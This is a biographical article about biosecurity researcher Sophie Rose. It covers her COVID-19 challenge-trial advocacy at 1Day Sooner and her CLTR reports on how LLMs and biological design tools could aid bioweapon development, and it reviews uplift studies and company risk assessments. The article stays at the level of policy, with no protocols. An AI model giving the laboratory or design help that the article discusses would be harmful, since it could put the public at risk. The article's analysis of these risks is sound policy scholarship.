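# Sophie Rose: biosecurity researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

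## Education, career and present position

Sophie Rose is an infectious disease epidemiologist and biosecurity policy researcher. She became known in 2020 as a co-founder of 1Day Sooner, a group that represents people willing to be deliberately infected with COVID-19 for vaccine research. She later joined the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), an independent London think tank that advises the UK government on extreme risks. There she wrote about how artificial intelligence (AI) might help someone develop a biological weapon and how governments should respond.

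Biosecurity means preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats. CLTR uses the term broadly, to cover natural pandemics, laboratory leaks and bioweapons, but some specialists use it only for deliberate threats and use "biosafety" for laboratory accidents. Rose's work has dealt first with a natural pandemic, then with weapons programmes, and then with technologies that could make weapons easier to build.

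In oral evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Rose said she had spent her previous two years at CLTR largely on "how to leverage and govern emerging technologies" as a defence against biological threats.

### Stanford, Oxford and Johns Hopkins

Rose grew up in Brisbane and left Australia at 17 to study Human Biology at Stanford University in California, she told Marie Claire in a 2020 interview, *Coronavirus Vaccine*. She graduated with a Bachelor of Science in 2019. That December, before COVID-19 had become a public emergency, she moved to the University of Oxford "to do some research", though she did not name the group or project in the interview. She described pandemics as a subject she was already passionate about, noted that scientists had long discussed pandemic preparedness, and hoped that the experience of COVID-19 would inform health policy.

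In 2020 she and several people from her professional network founded 1Day Sooner to support human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers under medical supervision. She told Marie Claire that she had wanted to use the skills she already had. The work gave her a public profile early in her career, and TED lists her among its speakers as an infectious disease researcher and advocate for trial volunteers.

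She then took a second degree, a Master of Health Science in infectious disease epidemiology, the study of how and why infections spread through populations, at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health in Baltimore. She also worked as a Research Fellow at the school's Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and other health disasters and advises on policy for them. Her published biographies do not give the exact years of the degree or the fellowship, but both fall between the 2020 interview and her arrival at CLTR.

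She moved from pandemics to weapons in her next fellowship, which was part of the work on ending bioweapons programmes at the Council on Strategic Risks, a non-partisan American security policy institute. Epidemiologists who study natural outbreaks ask how a pathogen spreads and which measures slow it, but work on weapons programmes also requires asking who might want to cause an outbreak, what obstacles they would face, and how other governments could find out.

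Rose was still with the Council when she won a place in the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a part-time programme for people already working in the field. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023) lists her as one of 31 fellows chosen from more than 227 applicants. Others in her class came from organisations such as NATO, Europol and the White House science office. The programme had three workshops of several days each, with further meetings in between, so fellows could keep their jobs. Rose had previously been a fellow at the same Johns Hopkins centre as a member of its research staff.

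### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther founded CLTR. Dannreuther could be confused with Rose, since they share a first name and have both worked at this small organisation, but Dannreuther's background is in government. Her Centre for the Study of Existential Risk profile, *Sophie Dannreuther*, lists work across seven UK departments, including the Cabinet Office.

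CLTR defines extreme risks as high-impact threats with global reach, and it focuses on biosecurity, AI and how governments manage risk in general. Like other think tanks, it has no formal power. Its staff write policy papers, brief officials, respond to government strategies and give evidence to Parliament. In early 2024, CLTR advertised for another biosecurity adviser to develop and evaluate policies to reduce extreme biological risks, and then advocate for them (On Think Tanks, *Biosecurity Policy Adviser*). Rose's papers from this period also combine research with advocacy, as she and her colleagues wrote them to persuade a government to act.

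The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) hired Rose to build a biosecurity programme. According to *CLTR appoints Sophie Rose to lead its biosecurity policy work*, she was in charge of CLTR's main biosecurity recommendations and of bringing the biological threats facing the UK to policymakers' attention. Mercer called her both a research scientist and a "social entrepreneur", and Rose spoke of addressing "the full range of biosecurity risks that the world faces". Neither mentioned AI in connection with her post, although CLTR already worked on AI.

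The announcement of her appointment is undated, but Rose probably joined CLTR in late 2022 or the first half of 2023. CLTR described her as a current fellow of the Council on Strategic Risks, and Johns Hopkins still listed her under the Council on 12 January 2023. She was also the lead author of CLTR's response to the UK government's new Biological Security Strategy, published on 12 June 2023. A narrower estimate would be unreliable, because fellows apply some months before a programme announces them and the Johns Hopkins list may have been slightly out of date.

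Cassidy Nelson arrived soon afterwards as Head of Biosecurity Policy. She was already at CLTR when she, Rose and colleagues wrote *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, which suggests that she joined by about the middle of 2023. Nelson is a medical doctor with clinical and international experience that Rose did not have. According to the centre's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*, she had worked in communicable disease control in Australia and had consulted for the World Health Organization in Geneva and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in Washington. She had also co-led the biosecurity team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. When she was appointed, she was writing an Oxford doctoral thesis on detecting pandemics caused by new pathogens.

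CLTR described Nelson's duties in almost the same words it had used for Rose's. Rose had come to lead the programme, but she now appeared as Senior Biosecurity Policy Analyst beside a new head. Mercer presented the two as a "duo" who would run the work together, and CLTR did not say whether or how Rose's responsibilities had changed. The change of title is therefore weak evidence of a demotion. It is not unusual for a small organisation to appoint one person to start a programme and then a more senior person to head it.

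The order of her later titles is unclear. A May 2024 copy of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our Team* page lists her as Senior Biosecurity Policy Manager. She and Nelson are the only two of the eleven staff on the page with biosecurity in their titles. She introduced herself to the parliamentary committee as senior biosecurity policy adviser and mentioned two years' work at CLTR, which would put the session in about 2024 or 2025 and make "adviser" the later title. CLTR has used "adviser" and "manager" for similar posts in its job notices, so the difference may not amount to a promotion.

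Rose's team is small, and she wrote most of her work on AI with Nelson or with Richard Moulange and James Smith. Moulange came from machine learning, not public health. The Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange* profile describes him as a doctoral candidate in biomedical machine learning at Cambridge who had also held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Papers by Rose and Moulange draw on her knowledge of epidemiology and his of machine learning, and a reader usually cannot tell which of them supplied a given argument.

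### From pandemics to AI

The best summary of Rose's work at CLTR is *Sophie Rose*, a profile on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation. She worked on detecting and attributing genetic engineering, which means determining whether someone has altered an organism and, if so, who. She treated this as part of "deterrence by denial", a strategy of discouraging attacks by making them unlikely to succeed. She also evaluated ways of governing AI tools for biology and nucleic acid synthesis, the manufacture of DNA and RNA to order.

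All of these technologies are dual use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A laboratory that grows a virus to test a vaccine needs much of the same knowledge and equipment as one that grows it to cause harm. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Paxton and Yassif connect this with the lack of any monitoring or enforcement system in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975. Since legitimate and illegitimate work can look alike, it is very hard to know what a country's laboratories are for. Dual use also makes regulation awkward, because a rule that keeps a technology away from a would-be attacker may also keep it away from vaccine developers.

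Rose's work on AI concerns large language models (LLMs) and AI-enabled biological tools (BTs), which are easily confused. LLMs, such as the models behind chatbots, are general-purpose systems trained mainly on text. They can explain concepts, summarise published research or help with planning and troubleshooting, and anyone who can type a question can use them. BTs, which some authors call "biological design tools", are specialised models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences. A scientist might enter a sequence and get a prediction of the protein's three-dimensional shape, or specify a property and get designs for new proteins that may have it. Understanding these results and making the protein in a laboratory normally takes training.

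An LLM might therefore help someone who knows little biology, while a BT mainly helps people who already know a good deal. That division has become less firm. Tessa and Anemone (2025) report in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, their newsletter on organisations that work on catastrophic biological risks, that the research group SecureBio had built a test of how well LLMs and AI agents can operate biological models in a protein design task. If a chatbot can run the specialised tool for a user, the user needs less expertise.

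Rose's published biographies do not explain why she turned from pandemics to AI. In *Report launch*, their introduction to a 2023 report on AI and biological weapons, Nelson and Rose gave a general reason for studying the subject, warning that without a "calibrated understanding" people might either overstate the threats or fail to recognise them. Her earlier posts make the change look less abrupt, since she had already moved from vaccines to weapons programmes before she joined CLTR. With teams for both biosecurity and AI, CLTR was a natural place to study the two together.

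### Where she works now

Sources conflict on whether Rose is still at CLTR. In August 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still listed her as Senior Biosecurity Policy Adviser there, but its profile is undated and apparently goes back to a 2023 project. The organisation does not always keep such pages current. Its page on Moulange still calls him a doctoral candidate, whereas 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast, introduced him as CLTR's AI–Biosecurity Policy Manager and said he had a Cambridge PhD. Rose is missing from a third-party list of CLTR's staff from June 2026, but such lists are often incomplete, and she could have been left out for other reasons, such as being on leave.

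CLTR's recent publications do not show whether Rose still works there. The October 2025 update from its biosecurity unit mentions Moulange and another colleague, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, but it is a short account of current projects, not a staff list. An October 2026 copy of CLTR's *News* page has no item about Rose, but it shows that CLTR was recruiting a biosecurity policy manager and an associate or deputy director of biosecurity policy in December 2025. Those vacancies could mean that the team was growing, that people had left, or both.

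CLTR's team page from May 2024 is its latest firmly dated record that Rose held a post there. She probably gave evidence to Parliament after that, and there is no public announcement that she has left or has a new employer.

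## The case for infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines

Researchers usually test whether a vaccine works in a field trial, also called a phase 3 trial. They give some participants the vaccine and the rest a placebo, then wait to see who catches the disease in daily life. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose all the participants to the disease, so they do not have to wait. Rose argued in 2020 that COVID-19 justified such trials, and she volunteered to take part in one.

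### How a challenge trial works

In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) set out how this could work for COVID-19. Researchers would first look for a suitable dose by giving volunteers increasing amounts of virus until most became infected without falling more ill than people who catch it naturally. They would then recruit healthy adults aged 20 to 45 who had never been infected, assign them at random to the vaccine or a placebo, and leave time for an immune response. Everyone would then receive the chosen dose of virus and stay in isolation while staff measured, for example, how much virus was in their throats each day. Eyal and colleagues thought that about 100 volunteers might be enough, compared with several thousand in a field trial.

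The difference in size comes from how many participants are exposed to the virus. In a field trial, most people may never be exposed, and they provide no information on whether the vaccine works. The table compares the two designs for a vaccine that prevents 70% of infections, with half the participants on placebo. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Design | Participants | Share of placebo group infected | Infections on placebo | Infections on vaccine |
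|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial, virus common | 6,000 | 1% | 30 | 9 |
| Field trial, virus rare | 6,000 | 0.1% | 3 | about 1 |
| Challenge trial | 100 | 80% | 40 | 12 |

The challenge trial yields 52 infections from 100 people, while the field trial yields 39 from 6,000. A challenge trial also works when the virus is scarce, which was a worry in spring 2020. Two Chinese studies of the drug remdesivir had closed because they could not find enough patients, as Nguyen, Bakerlee and colleagues (2021) noted in *Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*. When an epidemic is growing fast, however, a field trial collects infections quickly and loses much of its disadvantage.

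A trial of 100 people cannot detect rare side effects, so Eyal and colleagues wanted to follow it with a safety study of at least 3,000 vaccinated people, including elderly people and those with other illnesses. Their plan removed the long wait for infections, but the safety study would take several months.

### The founding of 1Day Sooner

Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, credits Stanley Plotkin, Arthur Caplan, Nir Eyal and Marc Lipsitch with starting the public debate about COVID-19 challenge trials. Rose told Marie Claire that she had read a paper in the Journal of Infectious Diseases proposing such trials, almost certainly the one by Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith published on 31 March 2020. The paper prompted her to help found 1Day Sooner. Another co-founder, Josh Morrison, suggested the name, reasoning that a vaccine arriving even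 one day sooner could save thousands of lives.

Accounts differ slightly on when the group began. *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* (Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2022) dates it to April 2020 and reports a survey of people who signed up in April and May. In a TED talk recorded in October 2020 and released in November, Rose counted sign-ups only "since May" (transcribed in Amara's *How COVID-19 human challenge trials work*, 2020).

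Marie Claire reported more than 29,000 sign-ups from 102 countries, and Rose gave the figure as over 39,000 in the TED talk. These people had only expressed interest, since no COVID-19 challenge trial was recruiting yet. Rose hoped the number of sign-ups would help convince policymakers that a trial was viable. The group also pressed researchers and officials to start preparing, and Rose said the World Health Organization had cited the group in May as an example of the public engagement a trial would need.

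It is unclear how much the group influenced the British government. On 14 October 2020 more than 100 scientists and other professionals, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter on the group's website calling for challenge trials. Six days later the government announced plans to run one, according to The Stanford Daily's *To speed vaccine development, some go as far as volunteering* (2021). *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* (2022) presents the UK study as a response to the letter. But according to the *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London, who led the study, said that the government's Vaccine Task Force had commissioned the work in early 2020. The letter can at most have helped a plan that already existed.

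### Whether a trial would save time

Rose began her argument with the deaths caused by delay, telling her TED audience that 21 people would die of COVID-19 during her six-minute talk, which comes to about 5,000 a day. A one-day delay would cause fewer deaths than that, because no vaccine reaches everyone on the day it is approved, but her argument depends only on the number being large. She then said that a challenge trial could show in as little as a month, instead of a year, whether a vaccine seemed effective.

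Rose had co-written a less optimistic research paper a few months earlier. 1Day Sooner funded the paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, and Rose was the fourth of its fourteen named authors. They estimated that the trial itself would take at least two months: two weeks to isolate and screen the volunteers, two for the vaccine to take effect, and four to follow the infection. Before that, a manufacturer would have to produce the virus to medical standards and get it approved, which would take about four months at the fastest. Finding the right dose would take about another four months. They concluded that challenge trials were unlikely to help test any vaccine that had already reached human trials.

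Critics expected an even longer wait. A US National Institutes of Health working group thought that a sufficiently safe challenge model would take one to two years to develop and that large field trials would be faster, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH group weighs role of human challenge studies for SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development* (2020). *Controlled human infection models and SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*, a summary from the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, where some of the group worked, adds that challenge trials might still inform later rounds of vaccine testing.

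The two sides largely agreed about the first vaccines but differed more on what to do next. Nguyen and colleagues wanted preparations to start immediately, as insurance. If no leading candidate had been shown to work by the end of 2020, researchers could run one large challenge trial of perhaps a dozen others alongside a field trial.

Even a quick result might not apply to the people most at risk. The volunteers would be young and healthy, and researchers would pick a dose that caused only mild illness. Some influenza vaccine candidates prevent severe disease better than mild disease. Nguyen and colleagues warned that a COVID-19 vaccine that did the same could look ineffective in a challenge trial.

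By October Rose was also arguing that challenge trials would be useful even if the first field trials finished sooner. She said in the talk that the world would need several vaccines because it lacked the infrastructure to immunise eight billion people with one kind. Some leading candidates also had to be kept extremely cold, which is hard where electricity is unreliable. This argument is stronger than the one-month claim because it allows for the long preparation that her own paper described.

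### The risk to volunteers

Rose accepted that a trial could kill someone. She told Marie Claire that, according to American and Chinese research, one in 3,000 people aged 20 to 29 died from COVID-19. She called this equal to the risk of donating a kidney, "which is something we freely allow people to do". In the TED talk she gave a lower figure, about one death per 20,000 infections, and said giving birth in the United States would be more dangerous for her.

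She did not explain the change. The magazine published the interview in November 2020, but Rose probably gave some of her answers that summer, because she spoke of the reaction to George Floyd's death as current news. Her earlier figure may have come from a time when testing missed many mild infections, which would have made the virus look deadlier than it was.

If a kidney donor's risk of death is one in 3,000, as Rose implied, then by her later figure donating would be nearly seven times as likely to cause death as taking part in a challenge trial. Neither that figure nor the earlier one applies equally to everyone in their twenties. Screening out people with health conditions would lower the risk, but men are at higher risk than women. Marsh and colleagues cite a fatality ratio 1.7 times higher for men, who made up 60% of the volunteers they surveyed.

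The comparison also leaves out the benefit of taking the risk. Donating a kidney helps the recipient, but volunteering for a trial helps other people only if the trial makes a vaccine available sooner or produces useful knowledge. Doubts about whether these trials would save time therefore weaken this part of Rose's case too.

*Vaccines for COVID-19* (2020) named two major concerns about infecting volunteers: scientists did not fully understand the long-term effects of infection, and doctors had no reliable rescue treatment for a volunteer who became severely ill. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* (2020) pointed out that typhoid researchers, by contrast, can give their volunteers antibiotics and draw on decades of study. Two points partly answered the concern about treatment. Researchers already ran challenge trials with common cold viruses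 that have no specific treatment, because the illness passes by itself, and early findings suggested that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths from severe COVID-19. On long-term effects, Rose conceded that "there's a lot we still don't know" but said she had volunteered anyway. Her choice does not settle how much uncertainty an ethics committee should accept on behalf of others.

Eyal and colleagues also argued that if a trial recruited people in places where the virus was spreading fast, many of them would probably have caught it anyway, so the trial would add little risk. This argument was more convincing in March 2020 than a year later, when volunteers could expect to get a vaccine instead. By January 2021 critics were arguing that the vaccine rollout had made challenge trials unnecessary, The Stanford Daily reported.

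### Consent

Rose thought adults who understood the risks should be free to take them. She said she would give her younger sister a kidney without hesitation, and that it made sense to let people take a similar risk for a vaccine that would benefit everyone around them. Some bioethicists worried that the trials would attract people who badly needed the money or who misjudged the danger. Nguyen and colleagues noted that participants who withdrew could stop contributing data but could not leave the facility while they were still infectious.

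Rose and eight co-authors tested some of these worries in the survey by Marsh and colleagues. They compared 1,911 people who had signed up with 1Day Sooner by late May 2020 with 999 other people recruited to resemble the US population. When the volunteers picked their top three reasons for signing up, 96% included helping others and potentially saving lives, and only 4% included payment. The volunteers were richer and better educated than the comparison group, and reported being less willing to take risks with their health and safety.

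The survey has some weaknesses. Only a quarter of the volunteers the researchers contacted completed it, and none of them was facing a real trial or a real payment. Almost 10% of the comparison group claimed to have donated a kidney or part of their liver, which the researchers considered implausible. If those people answered carelessly, the other comparisons are less reliable too. 1Day Sooner also supplied the volunteers, and Morrison co-wrote the paper.

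The results still make it unlikely that most of these volunteers were desperate for money. But the results cannot show that the volunteers understood the danger because, as the authors acknowledge, scientists did not agree at the time on how large it was.

### The UK challenge study

The first COVID-19 challenge study began in London on 6 March 2021. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked. Researchers put a small dose of an early strain of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 with no history of infection or vaccination. The volunteers spent at least 17 days in quarantine, received up to £4,565 each, and came back for check-ups until July 2022. Six received remdesivir as a precaution.

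Two volunteers had developed antibodies before they received the virus, so the main analysis left them out. Of the other 34, 18 became infected. One had no symptoms and the rest had mild illness. Nobody needed extra oxygen or hospital admission for COVID-19. This is reassuring, but 18 infections are far too few to check either of Rose's estimates. Even if the virus killed one in 100 such people, there would be an 83% chance of seeing no deaths among 18.

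The study did find signs of a lasting effect on memory and thinking. Infected volunteers scored lower on tests than uninfected ones, after allowing for their scores before the infection. The gap was still present a year later, though by then it was only just statistically significant. The researchers call the changes small, and none of the volunteers reported lasting problems. All the volunteers received the same dose and chance determined which of them became infected, so with groups this small, some other difference between them could have contributed. Even so, critics had worried about this kind of harm in 2020, and nobody could have told the volunteers beforehand how likely it was.

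The timing fits Rose's research paper better than her talk. In May 2020, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that vaccine testing could begin after eight months of preparation. The UK study started more than nine months after that estimate, mainly to find a safe dose of the virus, and did not test a vaccine. Countries were already using vaccines that had succeeded in field trials. In February 2021, *What are COVID-19 challenge trials and why do we need them?* (Joi, 2021) addressed why anyone still needed a challenge trial.

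Marsh and colleagues blame ethical concerns for much of the delay. An earlier start would have produced results sooner, but probably not soon enough to speed up the first vaccines. On Nguyen and colleagues' fastest schedule, preparations starting in late May 2020 would have led to a vaccine result around the end of March 2021. More than four months earlier, Pfizer and BioNTech had announced that their vaccine was 90% effective.

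The dose also infected only 53% of the volunteers. At that rate, about 26 of the 50 people on placebo in the earlier example would be infected instead of 40, so a vaccine trial would have needed more volunteers or a higher dose.

The study gives more support to Rose's claim that challenge trials would teach researchers things they could not learn otherwise, especially about people who never develop symptoms. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* (2025) reports that the study revealed very brief infections, in which isolated tests detected the virus but the volunteers had no symptoms and produced no antibodies. Field studies would probably miss most of these. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) describes a second UK study, in people who already had antibodies. The longer-term plan is to use challenge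 studies to test new vaccines that reduce transmission, such as those that act in the nose and throat.

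## How AI could help someone develop a biological weapon

Rose and her colleagues at CLTR wrote two reports on AI and biological weapons. Nelson and Rose wrote *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development* in October 2023, and Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson wrote *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse* in July 2024. Rose is listed first on the 2024 report, which often means that an author did the most work. The name order doesn't show who did more on the 2023 report, because some later papers cite it as Nelson and Rose and others as Rose and Nelson.

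### The risk chain

In the 2023 report, Nelson and Rose asked how AI tools affect each step of developing a biological weapon, from a malicious intention to a deliberate release. Biosecurity researchers call this sequence a risk chain. Nelson and Anders Sandberg published a simple version in 2020, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) summarises it. In that version, someone with a malicious or misguided intention forms a biological idea, turns it into data, makes a living agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it.

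An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its probability is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of finding the information they need and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work. An AI system that raised the first figure to 100% would make a successful attack about 11% more likely. Raising the second figure to 10% would double the likelihood.

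Nelson and Rose wanted to make "a more specific case for where and how" AI might contribute to misuse. Their method helps analysts avoid overstating the threat from an impressive tool that helps only with a step that was never very hard, or missing the threat from an unremarkable tool that removes the obstacle that used to stop people. Once analysts know which step a tool affects, they can also look for ways to intervene there.

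The method can still mislead if analysts assess each step separately without combining the results. An AI system that improved someone's chances by a fifth at each of six steps would almost triple their overall chance of success, though no single step would look alarming. The chain also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack would do, which matters especially for specialised biological tools.

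### What the two reports said about LLMs and biological tools

In the 2023 report, Nelson and Rose paid particular attention to BTs, specialised models trained on biological data. They sorted them by what they could do, how mature those abilities were and which uses might carry a high risk of misuse. They hoped this would show which abilities to monitor and let governments target their rules without holding back useful research.

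Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, called Nelson and Rose's sorting useful but noted that the pair did not suggest which tools were of particular concern. A regulator could therefore use the sorting to decide which tools to watch, but would need further work before deciding which to restrict.

Moulange and colleagues also credit the 2023 report with the point that BTs may shorten the risk chain. Biologists usually make and test many versions of a design because most do not work as intended. A model that accurately predicts which versions will work reduces the time, materials and expertise needed for testing.

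According to Peppin and colleagues, Rose and her co-authors argued in their 2024 report that LLMs could considerably help malicious users by improving laboratory experiments and troubleshooting. LLMs could also make computational biology easier by letting people describe an analysis in ordinary language instead of writing code. Both kinds of help go beyond finding facts, which was the main concern in many early studies of chatbots.

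Peppin and colleagues cite the 2024 report, among other sources, for the view that the risks from BTs came mainly from states and other sophisticated users with advanced knowledge of biology and machine learning. But the same four CLTR authors (Smith, Rose and colleagues) wrote in a policy paper, *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, that BTs could help with several steps of weapon development and that the risks were increasing rapidly.

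The two reports therefore differed mainly in emphasis. The first concentrated on sorting specialised tools, while the second dealt more with what LLMs could do in practice and who could benefit from each kind of AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an analysis which found that developers released almost as many BTs in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, so the 2023 maturity ratings must have gone out of date quickly.

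### What the early studies showed

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in December 2024 and concluded that the LLMs and BTs of the time did not pose an immediate risk. They found that much of the research was speculative or used weak methods. For LLMs, the central question was uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other resources alone, such as the internet.

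Soice and colleagues ran one of the first studies in 2023, asking three small groups of students without scientific training to use chatbots to plan an attack. They concluded that LLMs would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. But they had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not tell how much the chatbots helped.

Two studies from early 2024 compared people using the internet alone with people who also had an LLM. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, put 45 people with varied expertise into teams and randomly assigned each team to one of the two conditions. Experts did not score the LLM teams' plans significantly higher. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and also found no statistically significant uplift. With the LLM, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 points higher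 for the students, but these differences could be due to chance.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the effect is zero, especially in a small study. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged this and warned against dismissing future risks. Their stronger objection was that all these studies tested planning on paper. None examined how better information would affect the later steps, where an attacker would need materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues asked for "whole-chain risk analysis" that would include those steps.

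Rose's own method also began with the whole chain, so Peppin and colleagues disagree with her less than it first appears. They treated the 2024 report's claim about laboratory troubleshooting as a separate possibility that few researchers had tested. The two groups differ over how much weight to give a plausible mechanism before anyone has measured its effect. Rose and her colleagues thought the risks from BTs already justified government action, while Peppin and colleagues wanted better threat models and measurements to guide policy.

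Four of the critique's 13 authors worked for the AI developers Cohere or Mistral, which have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. Peppin and colleagues thanked Moulange for his comments. They published a version of the critique at a computing conference in June 2025, but most of the AI systems they discussed were at least a year old by then.

### Whether LLMs can replace hands-on skill

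Laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If this is a strong barrier, even excellent written instructions from a chatbot may not help a novice much. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide had the necessary skills and access to materials.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that this barrier is weaker than many safety assessments assume. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and to past efforts to write down the steps of difficult virology work. From these cases they identified the elements of a successful technical project that an LLM can describe. They questioned three models from 2024 about a virology procedure, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that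 such models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

Their conclusion goes further than their test supports. They showed that the models could describe the work, but not that a novice could follow the description. They also chose the questions themselves, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since tested this more directly in a large laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The LLMs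 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The researchers had assumed that LLMs would roughly double that number, and subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted the same for a companion study.

| Share completing the three central tasks | LLMs and internet | Internet only |
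|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the LLM group and five in the internet group succeeded. With so few successes, the confidence interval includes everything from LLMs cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

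Other results were more favourable to the LLMs. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the results, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

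The trial gives some support to Rose's 2024 argument that LLMs can help people with laboratory work, but help from the models of mid-2025 achieved little for novices. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. People who used the LLMs more did not do better in cell culture. In another task, the models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and materials.

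There is also no agreement on how much uplift to a novice would be meaningful, a point for which Hong and colleagues cite Rose's 2024 report. A 1.4-fold improvement could be unimportant if almost everyone still fails at a later step, but more worrying if many people try. The trial cannot show whether it would matter, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials or link the tasks into one project.

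LLMs have had much larger effects on written tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices without them across eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Four of the sets had expert scores, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of them. But they did worse than the LLMs alone, which suggests that they did not always recognise or use the models' best answers.

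People who already know some biology may make better use of the models. When Anthropic tested its models in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully viable. This supports concern about skilled users, but the test assessed only written protocols, like the studies Peppin and colleagues criticised.

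AI companies have also changed their assessments. In 2024 OpenAI judged that its o1 models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one, because the models could not replace hands-on skills. By the winter of 2025–26, several leading companies had concluded that their models might help a novice create a biological weapon without safeguards in place, according to NTI, an American security organisation. This does not mean they had shown that a novice would succeed, since a company can add safeguards as a precaution. But the 2024 conclusion that LLMs pose no immediate risk is no longer reliable for current models.

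### Whether biological tools can design new threats

An LLM mainly affects how many people can use existing knowledge. A BT might instead help an expert make something more harmful than what already exists, so evidence from novices cannot show how dangerous BTs are.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) gives reasons for caution about how much these tools can do. Designing a protein is a relatively simple biological problem, though it still involves many factors. A virus or bacterium that can copy itself and spread is much harder to design, build and test. A model would have to predict several traits at once, including how the organism causes disease and how it passes between hosts. These traits depend on many interactions between the organism and its host, and scientists have too little good data to train models that predict them reliably.

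Peppin and colleagues had made a similar point about data, which are expensive to produce and often belong to companies. They expected progress in BTs to be slower and less predictable than in other kinds of AI. They also noted that even AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could be less useful than laboratory measurements in drug discovery.

Researchers have since used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as the first time that generative AI had designed an entire genome. The result shows that AI can design a complete, working virus, at least in a simpler case, but the virus infects bacteria and not people, so it does not show that AI can design a human pathogen. The National Academies' distinction between designing a protein and designing a whole organism is still useful, but the gap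 has narrowed.

A skilled team would still have to make and test any such design, so the 2024 view that BTs mainly help sophisticated users remains plausible for creating a new pathogen. It is less certain that only sophisticated users can operate the software.

### AI agents that operate biological tools

Many BTs are hard to use because the user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, often write some code, and interpret the results. An AI agent, a system that plans a task and uses software to carry it out, could do some of this. The 2024 report partly anticipated this change, arguing that LLMs would let people do computational biology in ordinary language.

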